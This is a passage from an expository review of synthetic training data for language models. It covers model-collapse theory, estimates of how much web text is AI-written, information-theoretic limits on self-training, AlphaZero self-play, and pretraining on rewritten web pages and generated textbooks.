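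*Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in three settings where earlier researchers had demonstrated collapse: fitted Gaussians, kernel density estimates (a kind of smoothed histogram) and fine-tuned language models. The language model was Google's Gemma 2, fine-tuned on Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. Replacing the data led to collapse in all three settings, while accumulating it kept the loss on real data bounded.

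Kazdan and colleagues then tested a more realistic version, since a developer may not have enough compute to train on all of the growing body of text. Real and synthetic data still accumulate, but each generation trains on a random subset of fixed size. By round 10, a model trains on only about a tenth as many real examples as the first model did. The loss rose faster than with full accumulation and more slowly than with replacement, a degradation they describe as "slow and gradual rather than explosive". Schaeffer and colleagues say that the loss appears to stabilise, but that no one has proved it must.

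Kazdan and colleagues also varied the amounts of real and synthetic data. A little synthetic data lowered the loss when real data was scarce, but any amount raised it when real data was plentiful. One plausible explanation is that synthetic examples contain the generator's errors, so they help only while the model's own errors are larger.

### How little outside data is enough

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) reaches a conclusion that sounds stronger still for exponential families, which are distributions, such as the Gaussian and the Poisson, that a limited set of averages determines completely. Marsili sums up the finding as "a single new data point is enough to prevent model collapse" in Foffano's article of the same name from the physics institute ICTP. Foffano reports that the paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

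The simplest case is a model of a coin, with one parameter, the probability of heads. In each round the model generates M flips, and the share of heads among them becomes the new probability. Like the frequency of a rare phrase in the replace loop, this probability drifts until it reaches 0 or 1 and then stays there. If every round also includes one flip of the real coin, a model that has drifted to all heads will eventually receive a real tail, which brings the probability back below 1.

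This works however large M is. More synthetic flips dilute the real one, but they also reduce the random error that causes the drift. The pull of the real flip and the variance of the random error both shrink in proportion to 1/M, so their ratio stays the same.

The model escapes collapse without becoming accurate, however. If m real data points arrive in each round, the long-run probability of any setting of the parameters is proportional to

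exp(−2m × D)

where D is the KL divergence from the real distribution to the model's, a measure of how different the two are. This is roughly the uncertainty that someone would have after seeing only 2m real examples. For a fair coin with one real flip per round, it makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely in the long run. With 100 real flips per round, the probability would usually stay within about 0.07 of one half. In this model, what matters for accuracy is how much fresh real data arrives each round, and the synthetic data cannot make up for a shortage.

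Results about coins also may not hold for language models. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes and work in a very different regime. Each coin flip gives information about the coin model's only parameter, whereas one document contains no information about most of the facts a language model might forget.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study the accumulate loop for a much wider class of models. They assume that each model fits its data by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the training data most probable, which is also the aim of minimising next-token loss. Their theorem also requires the model family to be smooth, so that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the probabilities, and every parameter to have a detectable effect on the data.

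Under these conditions, if each round adds n examples, the model's parameters stay within a distance of order 1/√n of the true ones with high probability. This holds after any number of rounds T, even if the share of real data shrinks towards zero, as long as n grows at least as fast as a certain power of log T. As in linear regression, though, the guaranteed accuracy depends on the size of one batch and does not improve as more synthetic batches are added.

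Barzilai and Shamir also show that accumulation can fail without smoothness. In one of their constructions, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the model family also allows a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in an extremely narrow spike. The first model is almost perfect, but it gives values above 2 a probability of order 1/n, so there is a fair chance that at least one of the n values it generates lands there. The next model places the spike on this stray value, which makes the value enormously probable, and moves a sizeable share of the total probability along with it. The second model can therefore be badly wrong even though all the real data remain in the training set. In another construction, collapse occurs at every sample size, after a number of rounds that can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly with n.

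These examples are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately. That seems optimistic about the parameters, since many changes to a large network's parameters barely alter its output. In *A Theoretical Perspective*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse transformers that learn from examples in their prompt, which is closer to how language models work. They show that a constant share of real data is enough for the loop to converge.

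On the web, models also learn from one another. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output. A model's error stays under control if the information from all its sources traces back to something stable, such as natural data. If even one source learns only from itself, its growing errors spread to every model downstream, including those that also have a reliable source.

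### When a small synthetic share does harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, make the opposing case. They study a single round of training and ask whether more data keeps helping when a fixed share of it is synthetic. Their setting is again linear regression, but the synthetic labels come from a rule that differs from the true one. They write c² for the average squared difference between the two rules' answers, so a small c² means good synthetic data. If p is the synthetic share and n the total number of examples, the error on real data is approximately

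σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term falls as the dataset grows, just as it would with real data alone, but the second does not depend on n. If c² stays fixed, the error cannot fall below p²c² unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Giving the synthetic examples a lower weight does not help for long, because the best weight also approaches zero as the data grows.

The first version of the paper says that a synthetic share "as little as 1%" can cause this. *Context Collapse* (2026) gives the figure as 0.1%. Both are correct as mathematics, since the formula has a floor for any fixed share, but the floor may be very low. Suppose that σ² and c² both equal 1. The floor then equals the ordinary error at the following dataset sizes:

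| Synthetic share | Error floor | Examples per input dimension at which it equals the ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

If 1% of the training data were synthetic, a developer would notice little effect from the error floor until the dataset became very large, but at 50% the floor matters almost immediately.

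Dohmatob and colleagues also asked whether synthetic data harms larger models less. In their theory, this depends on the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. Below that size, poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, because they can reproduce its errors more closely. Above it, extra size may reduce the harm but does not remove it. In a small simulation with 500 examples, larger models did best when the synthetic data was good, and models of intermediate size did best when it was bad.

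They tested these predictions on GPT-2 models and BabiStories, another set of machine-written children's stories. One model with 124 million parameters generated the synthetic stories. When new models trained on a mixture of these and the originals, even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. The researchers expect the curves to flatten eventually, so the experiment supports the direction of the theory more than the predicted floor. In another test on synthetic stories alone, models of up to 204 million parameters at first did better than the smallest one, but after about 30 billion tokens the smaller models had lower loss.

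Today's largest models train on many more tokens than they have parameters. If the analogy with regression holds, they are on the side of the threshold where increasing model size makes the problem worse. The analogy is loose, though, because tokens are not independent examples and language models are far from linear.

The order of training also matters. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analysed stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that underlies the training of neural networks. When they mixed real and synthetic data at random, the floor appeared, again in proportion to p². It disappeared when they trained on all the synthetic data first and then on all the real data. In that order, the synthetic data only determines the starting point for training on real data, and enough real data can correct the errors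 left by the first stage. A developer can use this order only if they know which data is synthetic.

### Why both results can be true

The two sides make different assumptions about the generator's errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues start with a generator trained on T real examples, so its only errors are random, and their size depends on T. Later generations add more random errors, which partly average out. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a generator with a fixed bias, which more samples cannot average away because every sample shares it.

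They also measure different things. In the accumulate loop, the amount of real data is fixed, and the question is whether error grows over the generations. In the strong-collapse setting, the real data grows along with the synthetic data, and the question is whether error keeps falling. An error that levels off therefore counts as avoiding collapse in the first setting but as collapse in the second.

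The formulas agree where the settings overlap. If the generator learned from T real examples, c² is about σ²d/T, the generator's expected error. By the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, a model that trains almost entirely on this generator's output will then stop improving when its error reaches about σ²d/T. In the accumulate loop, the error ends up at most 64% above that level. Both results suggest that unfiltered synthetic text is a poor substitute for more human text, but neither gives much reason to fear that models will become useless as long as human text stays in the mix.

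For a real language model, the bias assumption seems more realistic. Models consistently produce certain wordings and repeat the same misconceptions, and developers' sampling settings cut off the same tails of the distribution each time. But the size of c² is unknown, and it surely differs between subjects such as arithmetic and local history.

### How much of the web comes from models

The synthetic share is easier to estimate. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) examined about 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. The study used Open Pangram, a detector that scores text from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully AI-generated, and counted every page that scored at least 0.2, so the count includes pages that people wrote and a model substantially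 edited.

In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The overall share is much lower because a crawl contains many old pages.

The higher figure is less certain because, as the Pew Research Center notes in its methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and these are not a random sample. However, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal et al., 2026) reports a matching figure. It used the Internet Archive and found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

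The detector also makes mistakes. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which were presumably written by people. It agreed with the same company's commercial detector on 96% of pages, but two detectors would often agree by chance when most pages are human-written. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tried to correct for such errors. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, and used texts of known origin and pages from before 2022 to estimate how often their detectors raise false alarms or miss AI text. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%), much higher than Pew's 10%. They included only pages with at least 500 characters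 of main text, which may explain some of the difference. Because two careful studies differ this much, the true uncertainty is clearly much wider than that interval.

Visokay and colleagues found that the share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. It may not keep rising that fast. They cite an analysis by the firm Graphite in which the AI share of newly published English articles stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. If the same is true of the whole web, the total share will keep rising as new pages accumulate, but it won't exceed the share among new pages.

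The AI text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many well-linked sites link to them, and found that the share of AI text was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most connected. Pew found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of .com pages in 2026, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. A developer who favours well-connected or institutional sites will therefore collect less AI text than these totals suggest, even without a detector.

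Some of the models' habits already appear in the text. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023, and the frequency of words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. A model trained on these pages will learn the habits as though they were ordinary human usage.

If a developer sampled pages at random from the August 2026 crawl, a synthetic share of 24% would put the floor in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula at about 6% of c². That limit could be serious or negligible, depending on how wrong the AI text is. A page that someone drafted with a model and then corrected may be as accurate as one written by hand.

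Developers can also keep the crawls they made before 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading developers already have such data. These crawls protect older knowledge fairly well, but they don't cover later events, discoveries and turns of phrase. To learn about these, a model depends on recent pages, and about a third of the recent pages that researchers have been able to date show signs of AI authorship.

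## Where new information can come from when a model generates its own training data

Every result on collapse so far depends on a particular kind of model or training loop. Information theory offers a more general argument against synthetic data. The data processing inequality, one of its basic theorems, seems to imply that a model can never learn anything from its own output. The theorem is correct, but people dispute what it implies for real training.

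### The data processing inequality

Suppose that someone picks a number from 1 to 16, each equally likely. Finding it takes four well-chosen yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty is four bits. Anyone who learns that the number is even has eight candidates left and needs only three more questions. The hint has removed one bit of uncertainty, and this reduction is the mutual information between the hint and the number. In symbols,

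I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Z.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to training. X is whatever the model ought to learn, such as what makes an answer correct, D is the training data, and Z is the trained model. The training procedure uses D and some random numbers but has no other access to X, so the model gives someone who already has D no further information about X, which is written I(X;Z|D) = 0.

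The proof splits the information that D and Z jointly hold about X in two ways:

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The last term in the upper line is zero, and the last term in the lower line cannot be negative. Therefore

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

A model cannot hold more information about X than its training data does. In a closed loop, model Z_t writes the entire training set for the next model, so Z_t is now the only link to X, and

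I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t)

This is the strongest theoretical argument against synthetic data because it holds for any architecture, amount of compute or prompt. At best, the next model contains as much information as the last one, and in practice sampling error will usually leave it with less.

The inequality means, for example, that a model can't discover the depth of a lake by writing more text if no training document records it. The model may write down a plausible depth, train on it and then repeat it with more confidence, but the answer is no more likely to be right.

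### What an outside signal adds

Li and colleagues accept all of this but point out that the most successful uses of synthetic data aren't closed loops. Suppose that training also depends on a signal S from outside the model, such as the result of running a test suite. The bound then becomes

I(X;Z_(t+1)) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

The extra term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains. When it is positive, the loop is open, and the next model can contain more information about X than the last, even if a model wrote every word of the training text. On this account, who wrote the text matters much less than whether anything outside the model helped to select it.

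For example, suppose the model has learned that the hidden number is even and generates a thousand guesses, spread over the eight even numbers. A new model trained on these guesses gets no information about which one is correct. Over many rounds of this, sampling error will probably concentrate the guesses on a single number, which has a one in eight chance of being correct.

If we add a checker that answers yes or no to each guess, the first answer provides about 0.54 bits of information on average. After at most seven answers, and 4.4 on average, the model has gained the missing three bits and can identify the number. A developer who keeps only the guesses that pass gets a fully synthetic dataset with no wrong answers.

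The value of each answer depends on how good the guesses are:

| Equally likely candidates | Information from checking one guess (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002 |

A perfect checker is therefore nearly useless for training a model that almost never guesses right. It is also useless once the model knows the number, because the model can then predict the result of every check.

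Li and colleagues go further and argue that a pass-or-fail signal is often more efficient than a written solution. If a problem has 1,000 correct solutions, a model that learns to reproduce one of them has to learn about ten bits of information that identify which one the author chose but don't affect correctness. A pass-or-fail check treats all 1,000 as equal. Their argument seems right for a model that already succeeds some of the time, but a model that never succeeds gets no passes to learn from, so the written solution is far more useful to it.

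### When the signal drifts or misleads

A judge model can stop providing an outside signal when it is trained on its own judgements. In ongoing work, Li and colleagues trained a model to judge whether responses met users' requirements, such as being concise or following a format. In one version, the judge inferred the requirements from the conversation, without a fixed list to keep its standards steady, and each round trained on the previous round's judgements. The judge accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so the problem was hard to see from inside the loop.

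They give no figures for this, so it is closer to an anecdote than an experiment. The inequality doesn't explain the direction of the drift, since it would hold equally well for a judge that came to accept everything. The case is still a good example of a loop that looks open because it has a separate judging step but is actually closed.

A model can also learn the wrong pattern from a fixed signal. Li and colleagues trained another judge on correct and incorrect solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic. By accident, all the correct solutions came from a family of models that wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones came from a terser family. The judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stalled, and accuracy only started to improve again after they rebalanced the data. The labels carried information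 about correctness, so the loop was open, but the bound doesn't limit which pattern in the labels a model learns.

An open loop is thus necessary but not sufficient for gaining information about X. Li and colleagues call their framework "primarily qualitative", and it does not predict how many examples a given method will need.

### AlphaZero as a test case

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, is a hard case for anyone who thinks that a model can't learn from its own output. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and no human games. Its neural network began with random parameters and improved through a repeated cycle:

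1. The network looks at a position, assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the result of the game.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and produces better move probabilities.
3. The program plays both sides with the searched moves until the game ends, and the rules determine whether it is a win, a draw or a loss.
4. Training moves the network's estimate towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards those from the search.

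AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess world champion, after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. The fully trained version then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. During training, it also found the twelve most popular human openings on its own.

According to Li and colleagues, the third step keeps the loop open. The network can't change who won, so its standards can't drift as the judge's did. This explains why the training is stable, but not how much AlphaZero learned. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, note that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, whereas the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. If the rules take up 500 bytes (4,000 bits), no number of game results can convey more than 4,000 bits about chess, because the rules determine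 every result. The games convey no information to an observer who has the rules from the start. Yet AlphaZero went from random moves to beating the champion, so it must have gained something that mutual information does not measure.

### What computation adds

Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to classical information theory's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already contain perfect play, since a short program could search every line to its end. But chess has about 10^47 positions, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning. At 70 million positions a second, Stockfish's speed in the match, visiting each position once would take more than 10^31 years. For any real player, knowing the rules is different from knowing how to play well, and getting from one to the other takes computation.

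They propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and call it epiplexity. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the number of bits needed to write down the data with the program's help, so it measures what the program can't predict. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that looks random to this learner. A page that repeats "01" has little of either. A page of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has no pattern to learn. Chess games and ordinary prose have some of both.

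Predictive V-information, a forerunner of this idea, also allows computation to create usable information despite the classical inequality, according to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026).

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve of a neural network. They record the loss on each new batch before the model trains on it, subtract the final model's loss on the same batch, and add up the differences. The result is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss averages half a bit per token above its final value over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The area is small both for data that the model learns to predict immediately and for data that it never learns to predict.

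The scaling law that Finzi and colleagues use implies that a trillion tokens of human text, given unlimited compute, contain about 0.09 bits of structure per token and about 2.7 bits that stay unpredictable. By this measure, a model can learn and reuse only about 3% of the information in text. This method is approximate. Their more rigorous method usually gives estimates several times smaller but tends to rank datasets in a similar order.

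To test whether computation alone can create structure, they used elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either 0 or 1, and at every step a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are just 256 possible rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later, measuring the result over 100 million tokens:

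| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Hardly falls | Low | High |
| 54 | Forms complex, partly predictable patterns | Keeps falling as compute grows | High | Medium |

All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of compute to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. Computation can therefore produce learnable data, though most computations are probably poor sources of it.

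A model can even learn a skill that the process behind its data never used. In another experiment, a simple program made up a table of probabilities for moving between eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence. Finzi and colleagues showed the model the sequence and only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence, which the program never had to do because it had the whole table. The model's loss reached the theoretical minimum.

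Rearranging existing data can also change what a model learns from it. In one experiment, models learned from records of human chess games, with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information in the classical sense. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder, and the models trained this way ended with a higher loss but had learned more structure, by the researchers' estimate. After further training, they were as good as the other models at chess puzzles and markedly better at judging which side was ahead.

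Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's own games, so their explanation of AlphaZero is an argument by analogy. But the explanation fits the training method well. In the second step of the cycle, the search uses computation to find better moves than the network would choose on its own, and the network then learns to choose those moves directly.

### From cellular automata to language

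Structure of this kind can help a language model slightly, even though the automata contain no words or facts about the world. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on 164 million tokens from automata whose update rules were small random neural networks, then pretrained them on human text or code as usual. Compared with models that skipped the first stage, these had about 4% to 6% lower perplexity in the main tests and reached the same loss with fewer tokens, up to 1.6 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

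In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested the approach on larger models, mainly with sequences of interleaved brackets. At 3 billion parameters, the bracket stage saved at least 21 billion tokens of later pretraining, and it still helped at 7 billion. An equally long first stage on ordinary text made little difference, so the extra training steps can't explain the gain. The useful stages seem to have taught models to retrieve information from far back in a sequence. But the benefit collapsed when the researchers removed web text from the later pretraining data, so the brackets helped models learn from human text but could not replace it.

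Self-play has been less reliable for language models than for chess. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a model invent programming puzzles and solve them, and checked the results by running code. The puzzles' estimated epiplexity, a measure of learnable information, fluctuated widely instead of rising. The puzzles also fell into a few patterns, and the model became worse at solving them. The loop had an exact outside check and plenty of computation, so neither is enough by itself. One likely reason is that a chess opponent in self-play improves whenever the player does, whereas a model that invents puzzles can drift towards trivial ones. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier system that tended to propose programs that only returned their input. They argue that such loops need to keep bringing in outside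 material, such as documents, but caution that epiplexity has not yet been widely validated.

### Why the bound does not predict test scores

None of this violates the data processing inequality, which only sets an upper limit that a model may be well below. The earlier finding that a better training recipe can have the same effect as five times as much data shows how much information ordinary training leaves unused. A benchmark also measures only a small part of what a model knows, so a model can learn a million street addresses without improving on a mathematics exam. Benchmarks partly measure how reliably a model applies its knowledge, and practice can improve this, for example in long multiplication, without teaching the model any new fact.

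In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on unfiltered, unchecked text sampled from GPT-2 itself. As the collapse experiments would suggest, the model became worse at predicting human text, and its perplexity on web pages rose from 24.7 to 26.6. But after fine-tuning on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard test of language understanding, its average score was 76.0, compared with 73.9 for a copy fine-tuned without first training on the synthetic text. When they also trained the generator to produce text with higher epiplexity, the average reached 76.7.

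This is weak evidence that a closed loop improves a model. About 1.8 of the 2.1 points came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score varied widely between runs. Training on the same amount of real web text worked about as well. When both the generator and the learner started from random parameters, the guided version of the procedure gave essentially no gain, so any benefit seems to depend on what GPT-2 had already learned from human text. Still, the experiment shows that test scores can improve while loss on human text gets worse, even in a closed loop.

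A developer who wants to improve a model with generated text has five possible sources of new information. When a model rewrites human documents, the new text can draw on information in the documents as well as in the model. A stronger teacher model may have learned things that the student has not. Verifiers and human judges can each add outside information by assessing the model's outputs. Computation can work out consequences of the information a model already has, as when a chess program improves by playing against itself, but it can't supply facts that don't follow from that information, such as the depth of a lake no one has measured.

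## Training from scratch on rewritten documents and generated textbooks

Developers make synthetic pretraining text mainly by having a model rewrite existing web pages or write textbooks on topics drawn from them. In most experiments, mixing some of this text with human text speeds up training. The results differ on how much synthetic text to use and how long the gains last, largely because researchers measure different things.

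### The two recipes

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, published their prompts for both recipes, with samples of the output. Rewriting takes three steps:

1. Take a page from a web crawl.
2. Ask a model to write the same content as a long article in the style of Wikipedia, or to convert it into question-and-answer pairs that cover everything on the page.
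3. Throw away outputs that are obviously broken, such as very short ones, and add the rest to the training text.

One sample starts from a shop's page for a Porsche intercooler, a part that cools the air going into the engine. The encyclopedia version turns the page's fragments into readable paragraphs and keeps the specifications. The question-and-answer version is less faithful: it answers a question about the standard part's cooling area with "100% more cooling area than the stock unit", which describes the shop's part instead.

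A generated textbook takes less from its source:

1. Show the model a web page and ask it to outline a ten-chapter textbook on the subject for a chosen audience, such as schoolchildren or experts.
2. Ask it to write each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers.

In one sample, the model outlined a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles baseball team's spring training. The outline mistakenly lists the Gulf Coast League as one of the team's two main fields. The model no longer has the source page when it writes the chapters, so it can't use it to correct such a mistake, and most of the detail has to come from memory.

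In 2023, Microsoft trained its early Phi models, which had fewer than 2 billion parameters, on a mix of textbook-style and web text. These models outperformed others up to ten times their size. The following year, a method called WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training) used smaller models to rewrite web pages and made pretraining more than three times as fast. This history comes from *BeyondWeb* (2025), by Pratyush Maini, Vineeth Dorna and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. Maini was also the first author of the WRAP paper.

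### A thousand small models

Kang and colleagues, who did most of their work at Meta, trained more than 1,000 models to compare the recipes. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. For the main experiments, the researchers used Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to generate the synthetic text. For each type of synthetic text, they made training sets that were 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% synthetic and filled the rest with pages from Common Crawl. They then measured the models' loss on 15 collections of human text, including books, court opinions and film subtitles.

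| Training text | Loss compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Only rewritten pages | About the same |
| 33% or 67% rewritten pages | Lower |
| Only textbooks | Notably higher |
| 67% textbooks | Higher |
| 33% textbooks | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |

Models trained on data that was one third rewritten text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone "at larger data budgets". Kang and colleagues do not specify which budgets produced this range, so some of it may come from fitted curves rather than completed training runs.

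The speed-up also leaves out the compute used for rewriting. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) estimates that producing each rewritten token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, while training on a token takes about 6 per parameter of the new model. When a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites for a 1-billion-parameter one, producing a token takes almost five times as much compute as training on it. If the developer rewrites a third of the text and uses it for only one training run, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times shrinks to about 2 to 4 times. The extra compute matters less if developers reuse the rewritten text, and much less if the new model is far larger than the rewriter.

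In a finer search with about 400 more models, Kang and colleagues found that the best share of encyclopedia-style text was consistently near 30%. The best share of question-and-answer text fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

Their conclusions about much larger runs are extrapolations. They fitted curves to the losses of 1-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the losses at 200 billion tokens to within about 0.4%, and then extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens. For model size, they fitted curves to models of up to 2 billion parameters, checked the fit at 3 billion, and extended it to 400 billion.

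These longer curves suggest that synthetic text helps larger models less. Models trained only on rewritten pages fall behind those trained on web text, a mix with 67% rewritten pages becomes slightly worse than one with 33%, and the advantage of adding textbooks shrinks. But every point on the model-size curves assumes 50 billion training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters would normally train on trillions, so the curves are weak evidence of how synthetic text would affect a real model of that size.

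The fitted curves also have different floors. The mixture with 33% encyclopedia-style text has the lowest, so it would do best even with unlimited data. The floors can differ because they include any lasting mismatch between the training text and the test text, as well as the unpredictability of human writing, which the training set can't change. Roberts and colleagues account for this in their own scaling law by letting the floor vary with the share of rewritten text.

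### Why rewriting helps without new facts

Several experiments in *BeyondWeb* separate the possible reasons. DatologyAI trained models with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Half of the text was good-quality human writing, and the researchers varied the other half:

| Other half of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same human text again | 45.5% |
| Poor-quality web pages | 45.6% |
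| More good human text | 46.2% |
| Summaries of the same human text | 46.7% |
| Rewritten poor-quality pages | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same human text | 49.2% |

Some of the gain comes from cleaner text. Web pages contain menus, slogans and broken sentences, and a model learns little of use by predicting these. Rewriting the poor pages raised the score by 3 points over using them unchanged. Training on summaries, which mostly condense the same content, raised it by 1.2 points over repetition. But cleaning can't explain the whole gain, because rewriting text that was already good helped even more.

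Restating a fact in several ways probably accounts for some of the rest. A model that sees the same sentence repeatedly can learn to reproduce its exact words without being able to use the fact in other contexts. If the fact appears in an article, an answer and a table, the wording changes each time, so learning the fact helps the model more than memorizing any one version.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) reports indirect evidence that variety in synthetic text matters. It compares two small models that rewrote web pages as mathematics problems. Qwen3 followed the instructions perfectly, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions, yet SmolLM2 produced the better training data. In a sample of 1,000 texts, 115 of Qwen3's began with identical wording, whereas SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The researchers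 think Qwen3's texts were too similar for a model to learn as much from them. SmolLM2 had also been trained to rewrite text, which may partly explain why its data was better.

The format of the training text also matters. Less than 4% of the web text that DatologyAI examined was conversational, but people mostly use language models by asking questions. Raising the conversational share to 50% using only human-written text increased the average score from 43.2% to 44.1%. A 20% share was enough for nearly all of this gain.

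The rewriter may also slip in knowledge of its own. If that were the main benefit, larger rewriters should keep producing better training text, and mostly they do not:

- Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter rewriter beat one with 3 billion, but 70 billion parameters gave no further gain and made encyclopedia-style text worse.
- DatologyAI saw scores rise from 47.3% to 48.8% when the rewriter grew from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but only to 49.2% at 8 billion.
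- Niklaus and colleagues compared five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and found little benefit above 1 billion parameters for most prompts. One exception was a prompt that asked for planning before rewriting, which worked better with 4 billion.

The thresholds differ, perhaps because the studies used different prompts, tests and generations of models. But all three studies suggest that rewriting takes modest skill and little knowledge.

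Roberts and colleagues came closest to removing all outside knowledge. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text, then taught it to rewrite using 1,000 examples from a stronger model. They had it rewrite the same 5 billion tokens and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and rewritten text. At every size they tried, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture produced a lower loss than training on the original text alone, however many times it was repeated.

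The examples contained only 7 million tokens, too few to hold many facts, so most of the gain probably came from information in the original text that ordinary training had not used.

### Rewriting when human text is scarce

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested how far rewriting can stretch a small stock of human text, using 200 million tokens from about 164,000 web pages. They put no limit on training compute and looked for the best model with 300 million parameters. Without synthetic text, the lowest loss they could reach was 3.55.

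They then had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, rewrite each page up to 32 times as an encyclopedia article. Loss on unseen web pages fell each time they used more versions, but it had almost levelled off at 3.41 by the 32nd. They estimate that matching this loss without synthetic text would take 1.48 times as much human text. By that estimate, about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens lowered the loss as much as 96 million more human tokens would have, so each synthetic token helped roughly a fortieth as much as a human one.

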